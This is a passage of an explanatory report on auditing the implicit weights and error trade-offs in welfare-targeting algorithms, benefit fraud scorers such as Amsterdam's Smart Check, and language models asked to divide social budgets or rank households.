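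The team surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023 to find out what the public wanted. Respondents chose between giving different amounts of money to different households, which showed the amounts at which they were indifferent. The median answers gave slightly more weight to indigenous households and much more value to children's health than the 1999 ranking did. Respondents also expected parents to undervalue their children's health, and their other answers supported some paternalism. The survey is a loose benchmark because it took place 24 years after the ranking and its estimates for income and household size were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

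Using the residents' preferences would have changed who got priority much more than it would have changed the average results. The priority figure for indigenous households would have risen to 2.289, while average consumption would have risen by only about 1.4%. An agency that reports only average outcomes could therefore miss a large change in who benefits.

After the government revised the poverty score in 2003, the weight on indigenous households became slightly positive, close to the residents' figure. An agency can run the same audit on a proposed formula before adopting it. According to VoxDev, a civil society group could also run the audit without the agency's permission, although the group would still need the formula and some evidence about gains.

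### A target can set a weight

Software often predicts something other than how much people would gain from a programme, and the difference can act as an unwritten weight. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that American health systems use to pick patients for extra care from nurses and doctors. The software was meant to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted how much their care would cost the following year.

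The team compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software did not use race, but at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. This was because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions. Poverty, transport problems, mistrust of doctors and discrimination can all keep people from getting care.

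If the number of conditions measures need, the software treated 4.8 conditions in a Black patient like 3.8 in a White one. A condition in a Black patient therefore had an implicit weight of 0.79 (3.8 ÷ 4.8) relative to one in a White patient. Checking the software's predictions against its target, cost, would not have revealed this, because they were about equally accurate for both groups.

Correcting the gap would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers calculated this by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the cutoff were equally sick. They also trained new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

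Doctors made the final enrollment decision for many patients, but this reduced the bias very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that followed the scores without regard to race. The manufacturer later confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer then worked with the researchers and found that having the algorithm predict a combination of cost and health reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

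The 0.79 figure is a weight on need, not on benefit. The health systems assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most, and the study didn't test that. An auditor can still ask the developer to train the model on two or three reasonable targets and report each group's share of places under each.

### Tiers, shares and weighted sums

Some systems put people into categories and serve the top category first, which is different from giving that category a high weight. If L households have a weight of 4.17, an H household can still come ahead of an L household if it gains more than 4.17 times as much. Under strict tiers, the L household stays ahead however much an auditor raises the H household's gain, so the hand-worked check gives only a lower limit for the weight.

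Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare strict tiers with a system that gives each category a fixed share of the budget. They call the second system weighted prioritisation, but its weights apply to shares, not to individual gains. Under tiers, everybody in the top categories gets a place until the budget runs out partway through one category. People in that category have an equal chance of the remaining places, and people below it get nothing. Under fixed shares, a person's chance of a place is the number of places allotted to their category divided by the number of people in it, up to a maximum of 1.

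The paper applies both systems to shelter data from a large North American city, giving families priority over single adults for permanent housing. Refugees were more likely than others to be in families. With enough housing for only 5% of the shelter population, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of everyone else got a place under strict tiers. Refugees' chances were 26% higher, though an official might see only a gap of 1.1 percentage points. When families instead received 70% of the places and single adults 30%, the relative gap fell to 13%.

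When places are scarce, a small change in the budget can greatly alter the ratio between two groups' chances under tiers. If one group has a 40% chance and another has 1%, the first group's chance is 40 times as high. Adding one percentage point to each cuts the ratio to about 20 but leaves the absolute gap unchanged. Under fixed shares, the ratio stays the same as the budget grows, until one category has places for everybody. An auditor should therefore report both the ratio and the absolute gap, and recalculate them for the smallest budget the agency expects.

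Fixed shares can leave the priority category worse off if its number of applicants grows. If 700 families compete for 70 places and 700 single adults for 30, a family has a 10% chance and a single adult has 4.3%. If the number of families triples, their chance falls to 3.3%, below that of single adults. The formula hasn't changed, so the auditor would have to check the number of applicants to notice.

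### Without a trial

Few agencies have a trial like PROGRESA's. Many systems instead rank people by risk (how badly they are likely to do without help), assuming that people at higher risk gain more. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) tested this assumption using five trials of grants to very poor Indian families, American job training, small school classes and two medical treatments. Higher-risk people tended to gain somewhat more in most of the trials, but the estimates were very uncertain, and job training showed no clear relationship.

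Even with trial data, predicting who would gain was difficult. Choosing people by predicted gain clearly beat choosing them by risk only in the trial of class sizes. In a simulation that made the predictions much better by giving the model part of the outcome in advance, choosing by gain produced a larger total benefit than choosing by risk in all five cases. It usually remained at least as good when the data were deliberately biased.

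An agency might say it ranks by risk because it cares most about people who are badly off. Where choosing by gain worked, justifying a ranking by risk in this way typically meant giving a person at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times the weight of a person at the 25th. Sharma and Wilder call such weights relatively extreme, but the Green Book formula favors L households over H households by nearly as much.

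An auditor who lacks reliable estimates of the gains can calculate how large they would have to be to justify the ranking. If a system puts H households ahead of L households for a training course, the declared weight supports that order only if H households gain more than 4.17 times as much as L households. The agency can then produce evidence of a difference that large or change the ranking. The auditor can also repeat the calculation with several plausible estimates from similar programmes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis when the available data are only a proxy for the outcome that matters.

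If the programme can't afford to serve everybody at once, the agency could also choose at random who starts first, as Mexico did. That would give the next audit a randomised trial to use.

### Errors that look like preferences

A low implicit weight doesn't prove that anybody wanted to disadvantage a group. The software may apply the declared weight correctly but underestimate what the group gains:

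implicit weight = weight in the software × (share of L's true gain predicted ÷ share of H's true gain predicted)

If the software uses a weight of 4.17 but predicts only 28% of what L households gain, while predicting H's gains correctly, the implicit weight is about 1.17. That is within the range from the hand-worked check. Better predictions would fix this problem, which raising the weight in the software would only hide.

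The auditor can tell the two causes apart if the agency keeps the gains that the software predicted. If the auditor uses those predictions in the second step, the result is the weight the software applied; with measured gains, it is the weight that people experienced. Without the predictions, the auditor can report the implicit weight and its effect on each group, but should not say whether it came from a choice or a mistake.

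Errors in the auditor's own first-step estimates also carry over into the weights, although correcting for them barely changed the PROGRESA results. Leaving out a characteristic is harder to correct. If a ranking favours one ethnic group and the model includes income but not ethnicity, the favouritism may appear as a preference about income. Björkegren and colleagues therefore advise including characteristics that might raise concerns about bias, as well as those the policy is meant to consider.

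### Several sets of weights that fit

Every weight between 1.11 and 1.20 fits the two rankings in the hand-worked example equally well. This uncertainty doesn't matter much when the declared weight is 4.17, because the whole range is far below it. But if the authority had declared 1.15, the auditor couldn't tell whether the system's weight was slightly too low or too high. The auditor should report the whole range and look for closer comparisons to narrow it.

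In a larger model, the estimated weights can depend on choices that the confidence interval doesn't reflect. The weight on indigenous households in PROGRESA became positive when the researchers measured consumption in pesos instead of logs. With logs, the same number of pesos is a bigger gain for a household that consumes less, so the model attributes more of a poor household's priority to its gain and less to its weight. The weight on indigenous households also became positive when the researchers used only eligibility data instead of the full ranking, and when they fixed the value of the outcomes in advance.

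In most of these versions, however, the weight was smaller than the ranking alone would suggest. An auditor could therefore report that the score exaggerated any favouritism towards indigenous households, but not that the programme definitely gave them less weight. As with a climate index, the auditor should choose the versions in advance and publish all of them.

### Rankings that no weights explain

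Suppose the system in the hand-worked example also ranks £100 for an H household above £95 for an L household. That requires a weight below 1.05, but an earlier comparison required one above 1.11, so no single weight fits both. The system might treat L households differently in different regions, use a cut-off that ignores small differences, or aim to give each group a fixed share. It might also be inconsistent.

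A ranked logit will produce a weight even from contradictory rankings, because it treats the contradictions as errors. The auditor therefore has to report how well the weights fit. For PROGRESA, the fit is loose. A random order of 7,767 households without ties would have a log likelihood of about −61,812, and the estimated weights raise it only to −60,930. On average, that makes each household's placement about 12% more likely than under a random order. The poverty score also used details, such as housing materials, that the model does not weight. The results can therefore describe general tendencies reliably but are little help in explaining why one particular household ranked above another.

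When the fit is poor, the auditor should publish the contradictory pairs and the share of comparisons that the best single weight predicts correctly. Estimating separate weights for each region or tier may then reveal a rule that the agency can explain. If no such rule emerges, the agency cannot truthfully claim that the system applies its declared weights, even if the average is close to them.

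## Measuring who bears the errors in benefit decisions

Many benefit systems have to recommend yes or no rather than rank claimants, and some of their recommendations will be wrong. A wrongly stopped claim deprives the claimant of money they are entitled to, while taxpayers fund any claim that is wrongly paid. The threshold for stopping a claim determines how many errors of each kind occur, so it implies a relative weight for claimants' and taxpayers' losses, even if nobody chose one.

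### The price inside a threshold

Let p be the estimated chance that a claim is ineligible, S the cost of a wrongful stop and M the cost of a wrongful payment. Paying the claim has an expected cost of p × M, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × S. A system that minimises cost stops the claim when paying would cost more. At the threshold, t, the two costs are equal:

t × M = (1 − t) × S, so S ÷ M = t ÷ (1 − t)

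If the threshold t is 0.2, the ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or one quarter. Of every five claims that score exactly 20%, one is ineligible. Stopping all five means four wrongful stops to prevent one wrongful payment, so it is worthwhile only if a wrongful stop does at most a quarter as much harm as a wrongful payment. A threshold of 0.5 is right if the two errors are equally bad. An authority that thinks a wrongful stop is four times as bad as a wrongful payment needs a threshold of 0.8.

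Doctors use the same arithmetic. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. That ratio seems reasonable for cancer, but it is harder to defend treating one missed ineligible claim as four times as bad as leaving an entitled family without money.

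The simple ratio assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives a fuller formula that includes the costs and benefits of correct decisions, which matter when a flag only triggers a check. Suppose each check takes £30 of staff time and costs an honest claimant £20 in delay, and finding an ineligible claim saves £600. A check is then worth making if p is above about 8%. Using the same threshold to stop payments would be very harsh.

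Some agencies keep the threshold secret, as the British department does for its advances model, but an auditor who has the scores and decisions can still estimate it. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) did this for emergency triage by fitting a curve to the decisions and the probabilities behind them, then calculating the cost ratio the curve implied.

### Counting the errors by group

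Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, half from group A and half from group B. Its software estimates each claim's chance of being ineligible at either 40% or 5%, and these estimates are accurate in both groups. With t at 0.2, it stops every claim rated 40%, which includes 2,000 claims from group A and 1,000 from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Ineligible claims (base rate) | 950 (19%) | 600 (12%) |
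| Claims stopped (flag rate) | 2,000 (40%) | 1,000 (20%) |
| Wrongful stops | 1,200 | 600 |
| Wrongful payments | 150 | 200 |
| Precision: share of stops that are correct | 40% | 40% |
| False alarm rate: share of eligible claims stopped | 29.6% | 13.6% |
| Miss rate: share of ineligible claims paid | 15.8% | 33.3% |

An eligible claimant in group A is more than twice as likely to be stopped as one in group B. This happens even though a stop is equally likely to be correct in both groups and the software treats claimants with the same risk the same way.

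A dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending, had the same structure. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the gap in false alarms followed from that equal reliability because the groups' reoffending rates differed, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the data.

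The conflict comes from a simple identity:

false alarm rate = flag rate × (1 − precision) ÷ (1 − base rate)

Multiplying the flag rate by (1 − precision) gives wrongful stops as a share of all claims in the group. Dividing that by the share of claims that are eligible gives the false alarm rate. If two groups have the same flag rate and precision but different base rates, their false alarm rates must differ unless the system makes no wrongful stops. An agency can sometimes equalise two of the three measures across groups, but the groups will then differ on another measure. For example, Chouldechova's version of the identity shows that equal precision and equal false alarm rates require unequal miss rates.

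Equalising a measure also has a downside. In the next table, the agency always stops 3,000 claims but varies how many come from each group. When it needs fewer stops in group A, it randomly chooses which of that group's 40% claims to stop. When it needs more in group B, it also stops some of that group's 5% claims.

| Rule | Flag rate, A and B | False alarm rate, A and B | Precision, A and B | Wrongful stops | Ineligible claims found |
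|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 40% and 20% | 29.6% and 13.6% | 40% and 40% | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Equal flag rates | 30% and 30% | 22.2% and 24.4% | 40% and 28.3% | 1,975 | 1,025 |
| Equal false alarm rates | 31.2% and 28.8% | 23.1% and 23.1% | 40% and 29.3% | 1,954 | 1,046 |

Enforcing either kind of equality stops more eligible people in total and finds fewer ineligible claims. Corbett-Davies and Goel object to equal error rates for this reason and recommend one threshold for everyone, applied to the most accurate risk estimates available.

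If investigators have treated one group more harshly in the past, a model trained on their verdicts will overstate that group's risk. Even a score that is accurate on average can disadvantage people. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a lender that turns down reliable borrowers in poorer areas because it judges applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring their own income and credit history. A difference in false alarm rates between groups is therefore a reason to examine the labels and the missing data, but it doesn't prove discrimination by itself.

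The best measure also depends on what happens after a flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false alarm rates for a decision to detain someone. Stopping a family's only income is closer in seriousness to detention. The agency should publish all the measures, but say before the test which one it will act on and why.

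### Claims whose outcome nobody knows

The auditor in this example knows which of the 7,000 paid claims were ineligible. A real agency usually investigates only the claims its software or staff have flagged, so it can calculate precision but not the miss rate. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that accuracy figures based only on known outcomes can overstate performance where it matters most. Wrongful stops can also go uncounted, because an eligible claimant who gives up may look the same in the records as an ineligible one who was caught.

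The agency can address this by investigating a random sample of the claims that the system would have paid. If it checks 500 of them and finds 25 ineligible, it can estimate 350 wrongful payments in total, with a 95% range of roughly 220 to 480. The range for each group would be wider, so small groups need larger samples. Someone should also recheck a sample of stopped claims without waiting for an appeal. The control group that the British department mixes with its flagged cases can partly serve this purpose.

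Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal analysis from February 2024, which the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) released only under freedom of information rules. It found significant gaps in referrals and outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality. A parliamentary committee later criticised the department for not doing enough to understand the effects of machine learning. The department then promised to publish its analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

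### Pricing a wrongful stop

Once the auditor has counted the errors, the authority needs to estimate the cost of each type. Suppose a wrongful hardship payment costs taxpayers the full £600. A wrongful stop costs the claimant £100 in late fees and borrowing before staff correct it, and the correction takes £50 of staff time, for a total of £150. That is a quarter of the cost of a wrongful payment, which justifies a threshold of 0.2.

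But the claimant is probably poorer than the average taxpayer. If the claimant is in an L household, whose income is half the reference, the Green Book weight is 2.46, so the £100 counts as £246 and the threshold rises to 0.33. For an H household, whose weight is 0.59, the threshold would be 0.15. With income weights, the agency therefore needs stronger evidence to stop a poorer person's payment. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that thresholds may differ when the costs of an error differ between people.

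Some people never appeal. If one in five wrongly stopped claimants gives up, the average claimant loses another £120 and the state keeps £120.

| Method | Cost of a wrongful stop | Cost relative to a wrongful payment | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights, everyone gets the money eventually | £150 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| No weights, one in five gives up | £150 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| L household's weight, everyone gets the money eventually | £296 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
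| L household's weight, one in five gives up | £471 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

Without weights, a claimant who gives up makes no difference to the calculation, because the state's saving cancels out the claimant's loss. An auditor should look for this offsetting in any business case that counts unclaimed money as a benefit. The table also counts every pound paid to an ineligible person as a full loss. If that person is poor too, an authority might give the payment some value, which would raise the threshold further.

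Other harms, such as an eviction or a false accusation of fraud, are harder to value in money. The authority can still give a range of values and check whether any of them would justify the current threshold.

Ignoring the harm from wrong decisions can be disastrous. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent out 470,000 incorrect debt notices, averaging about €1,650 each, as if a wrong notice did no harm. The Dutch government used an algorithm to build risk profiles for fraud in childcare benefits. Nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, faced false accusations over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Families went into debt, and the government resigned in 2021.

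### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own tool, Smart Check, in 2019, the year the childcare algorithm came to light. City caseworkers screen each welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find real problems in a higher share of them. According to one internal document, the tool would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

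Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's initial screening. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using a model that lets staff see how each characteristic affects the score. It used 15 characteristics, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the tool's official entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated and a third made the final decision.

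The city defined fairness as an equal share of wrongly flagged people in each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares this with other measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
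| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the last measure and non-Dutch applicants by the others. The city's measure also understated the gap among people who had done nothing wrong. In that group, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants, while the city's measure showed a gap of about 30%. The figures differ because about 60% of non-Dutch applications in this data counted as worth investigating, compared with 47% of Dutch ones. Even if the city had equalised its own measure, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have been about 31% more likely to be flagged than a similar Dutch applicant.

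The first test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had no consequences for applicants. Besides the gap for non-Dutch people, the model wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

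To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Applications with real problems counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. For applications without problems, the city did the reverse. This removed most of the gap by nationality on the city's measure. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the share of wrong flags grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

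The city then ran the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations increased but were about as likely as before to uncover a problem. But according to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, though it could not establish whether the model discriminated.

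The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. If they didn't, the city had no direct comparison with the old method. The sample was small as well. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 22% of 800 women and 18% of 800 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 20.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold in the pilot was too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applications. Elkan (2001) proved in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that changing the mix of cases in the training data can have the same effect as changing the costs of errors. If the true share in Amsterdam was 7% and the training share was 50%, a score of 0.56 would mean about a 9% chance that an application was worth investigating. The apparent cost ratio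 of 1.27 would then be about 0.10. This calculation is rough because the 7% figure reflects caseworkers' suspicions, not confirmed problems, but it shows why an auditor must check that a score is a real probability before interpreting the threshold.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The council agreed the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

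Stopping the model did not make the process fair. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias, according to the Pulitzer Center. Auditors who reject software should apply the same test to whatever replaces it.

### Whose view of the errors should count

Agencies like to publicise how fast they process claims. An Australian agency, for example, reported processing 1.3 million JobSeeker claims in 55 days, work that would normally take two and a half years. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in three samples how many extra wrongful rejections they would accept for faster decisions.

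The first sample consisted of 987 Americans, representative by age, sex and ethnicity, of whom about 20% were claimants. They rated 36 combinations of speed and error, in which AI was one to six weeks faster than a public servant but made 5% to 30% more false rejections. Ratings ran from 0 (definitely prefer the public servant) to 100 (definitely prefer AI). On average, participants would accept 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved. Claimants rated AI 5.9 points lower than non-claimants did.

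The second sample had 1,462 people in Britain, 48% of whom received Universal Credit. They accepted 5 percentage points more false rejections per week, and the gap between claimants and non-claimants was 5.7 points. Telling participants that claimants could appeal to a human did not significantly change their preferences.

The researchers also asked some participants to answer as if they belonged to the other group. American non-claimants overestimated claimants' support for AI by 6.4 points, slightly more than the real gap between the groups, so on average they did not anticipate that claimants would be more wary. British non-claimants overestimated it by 4.2 points, even though the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Non-claimants who had claimed in the past or knew a claimant were not noticeably more accurate. British claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by only 0.9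 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

In the third sample, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants and non-claimants valued accuracy similarly, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did. This makes it less likely that the earlier gaps came only from a general dislike of AI.

The differences were modest, about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and the choices were hypothetical. The study also compared wrongful stops with waiting time, not with wrongful payments, so it can't be used to estimate t. But it is good evidence against letting officials or the general public guess what a wrongful stop means to a claimant. In a representative survey, non-claimants would outnumber claimants by about four to one, so their mistaken guesses would dominate the average.

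Claimants should help estimate the harm of wrongly stopping a benefit, using their own accounts of missed rent, debt and stress. The finance ministry can estimate the cost of a wrongful payment. The responsible minister should then decide how much weight a wrongful stop gets relative to a wrongful payment, and publish that ratio. The decision should be the minister's because taxpayers also have a stake and somebody has to answer for it. If the ratio differs from the one claimants support, the minister should explain why.

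Consulting claimants achieves little if the agency has already decided to go ahead. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, whose advice led the city to remove age and some other variables. In March 2022 the council called for the whole experiment to stop. It argued that profiling every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead with the pilot.

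### When these tools reduce errors

Good targeting can spare eligible people from checks. Suppose random checks find 5 ineligible claims in every 100 and checks chosen by a model find 15, the same threefold advantage that the British department reported for its advances model. Finding 150 ineligible claims would take 3,000 random checks, 2,850 of them on eligible people, or 1,000 checks chosen by the model, 850 of them on eligible people. This reduction happens only if the agency makes fewer checks, and the comparison with random selection doesn't show that the model selects claims better than experienced staff do.

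Software can also prevent errors without judging anyone's honesty. Amsterdam has another tool that retrieves benefit recipients' income data, so they no longer have to send in paper declarations. The Algorithm Register's *Support income settlement assistance OIB* describes the paper process as error-prone and stressful.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asked why the city didn't look for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Errors in such a search do much less harm, since a false alarm results in little more than an unnecessary letter. Suppose a letter costs £2, and one in ten eligible people who receive it go on to claim £500. With equal weights, the claimant's gain is cancelled by the loss to taxpayers, so no letter is worth sending. If the claimant's gain is given the L household's weight of 2.46, a letter is worth sending once the recipient's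 chance of being eligible is above about 3%.

There is less evidence about what these searches achieve. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use are still comparatively rare. Before Catalonia's energy tool was introduced, more than half of eligible households were thought to miss out. Measuring the tool's effect would require knowing how many still do.

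## Testing language models that propose budgets

An auditor can count a benefit scorer's errors because the scorer has a threshold and a record of past decisions. A language model that divides a budget has no threshold, no such record, no formula to read and no agreed correct answer. Its split can also change between runs, because it generates text partly at random, or when the request is reworded. To find out which groups the model favours, an auditor has to run it many times on cases designed to test for this.

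### Dividing the Spanish and German budgets

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 divided social budgets of $390 billion for Spain and $1.2 trillion for Germany among 72 spending lines. Each model answered the same prompt six times per country in April 2026, which produced 48 budgets.

On average, the models gave pensions and older people 15.3% of the Spanish budget and 14.1% of the German one. The researchers' reference, built from OECD and Eurostat figures, is 40% to 45%. Housing got 8.7% and 8.2%, compared with about 2% in the reference. The researchers conclude that the models reflect what people talk about, such as the housing crisis, more than what governments spend.

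The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The prompt mentioned Spain's housing crisis and Germany's housing shortages, so the extra housing money may be a response to the prompt. The list of spending lines may also have affected the results. Pensions had five of the 72 lines and housing had seven, so a model that gave every line the same amount would put 6.9% into pensions and 9.7% into housing. GPT-4o put about 8% into pensions in both countries, close to that 6.9%.

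The categories don't match either. The reference has no line for education, justice or the environment, but the models had to fund all three from the same 100%. A rough correction is to keep only the five areas that appear on both sides and rescale them:

| Area | Models' average | Reference (midpoint) | Models, rescaled | Reference, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3% | 42.5% | 26% | 49% |
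| Health | 18.6% | 27.5% | 31% | 32% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 5.5% | 19% | 6% |
| Family | 5.9% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Housing | 8.7% | 2% | 15% | 2% |

The shortfalls in health and family spending almost disappear. Pensions still get only about half their actual share, and the excess in housing and employment grows.

Much of the remaining pension gap reflects legal commitments, because Spain already owes pensions to people who have paid contributions for decades. The reference midpoint would give them about $166 billion of the $390 billion, while the models' average would give them about $60 billion. No minister could make that cut in one year, but the prompt gave the models a total and a list of problems without listing legal commitments. Current spending is also not a standard of fairness, and someone who thinks Spain neglects housing could see the models' budget as an improvement.

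The differences between the models are harder to dismiss. For Spain, Claude gave pensions 25.6% and GPT-4o gave them 7.9%, so the choice of supplier could move about $69 billion. The paper's significance tests probably overstate the evidence for such gaps. It reports a test statistic of 49.5 for justice spending in Spain, but the maximum possible with 24 budgets is 23. The tests seem to have counted lines within an area as separate observations. The evidence for the pension gap doesn't depend on that test, because all six of Claude's Spanish budgets gave pensions between about 24% and 26%.

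GPT-4o and DeepSeek also produced almost the same split for both countries, although the prompts described different problems. An agency can't assume its own model would do the same. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and this version of Claude from May 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

### Efficient, equal or neither

Other researchers have asked whether language models prefer the largest total or the most equal shares, with conflicting results. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models hand out maths and question-answering tasks to 12 smaller language models of varying ability, and counted each task as a benefit, like an offer of work. Giving tasks to the most able recipients raised the return (correct answers relative to cost), while spreading the tasks lowered the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1. A model's score was its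 return multiplied by 1 minus the Gini coefficient.

Shi and colleagues' results look more like poor allocation than a preference for efficiency, although the paper concludes that most of the models put efficiency first and accept severe inequality. The models produced unequal results, with equality scores (1 minus Gini) between 0.42 and 0.64, compared with 0.82 for random allocation. But they weren't very efficient. The best return from any model was 69, while a simple rule that chose among the recipients with the best record achieved 122. Random allocation had a higher overall score than 15 of the 20 models. The models could see only the three most recent rounds, and some of the strongest general-purpose ones relied on the recipients' initial ratings instead of their results.

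The benchmark is more useful as a test of how easily instructions shift an allocation. When the researchers threatened ten of the models with penalties for inequality, the equality score rose by 0.08 on average and the return fell by about 6. Claude Sonnet 4's equality score rose most, from 0.49 to 0.72. Requiring one-sentence explanations had the opposite effect, and DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. An official who asks for a short answer to save time could therefore change how the model allocates the money.

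Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, report almost the opposite preference. They gave 11 models 208 invented medical cases, each with two defensible actions, and labelled each action with the ethical value it served. When one action was labelled as serving justice, the models chose it 57% to 70% of the time. Justice most often meant "equality" rather than priority for the patients in greatest need.

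Part of the conflict comes from the labels. Under Zhao and colleagues' definition, equality concerns whether a treatment costing, for example, $2 million a year is justifiable when it uses a disproportionate share of a limited budget. Refusing that treatment could equally count as efficient, because the money might help more patients elsewhere.

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested models as recipients instead of planners. Four pirates divided ten items of treasure, and the researchers asked the model whether its share was acceptable or whether it would swap. They compared the answers with those of 150 people who had seen the same cases. In one set of cases that showed everyone's items, people accepted 86% of the shares and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19%. The models took more than 80% of the swaps that would benefit both sides, while people took fewer than half. Some people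 also made swaps that helped someone else at their own expense, which most of the models never did.

Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models and found that the standard a model applied depended on the question. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models usually compared it with an equal share or with what others had, but when offered a swap, they usually reasoned about their own gain. Similarly, "Is this budget fair to rural areas?" and "Should we move £10 million to rural areas?" might lead a model to apply different standards to a budget, although nobody has tested that pair.

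These studies gave the models different roles and things to divide, so they don't show that models share a default way of dividing resources that an agency could correct for. The pirates had no needs or past disadvantages, and the recipients in the task benchmark were computer programs. An agency therefore has to test its own model on the kind of budget the model will advise on.

### Ranking households for housing help

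Language models can also rank people. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) used records from homelessness services in St. Louis, covering 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. Three small open models compared two households at a time and chose which should come first, and the researchers combined these choices into a ranking.

Pairwise choices can contradict one another. A model may put household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, which no ranking can satisfy. The coefficient of consistency measures how often this happens:

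coefficient = 1 − (circles found ÷ largest possible number of circles)

Thirty households form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, of which at most 1,120 can be circles. If a tester finds 112 circles, the coefficient is 0.9. The tester can calculate it without knowing the right ranking.

A second measure compares the rankings from separate runs. In St. Louis, the two measures gave different results. The Llama model had the fewest contradictions in all three groups of households. Qwen had the most contradictions for families and young people, but its rankings changed least between runs. Making more comparisons stabilised the rankings without reducing the rate of contradictions. An agency can therefore ask for more comparisons if a model's choices are consistent but its rankings vary. If the choices themselves are contradictory, a stable ranking may only mean that the method of combining them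 resolves the contradictions the same way each time.

Neither measure detects bias. A model that always put one ethnic group last could score perfectly on both.

### How far a model can move the person who uses it

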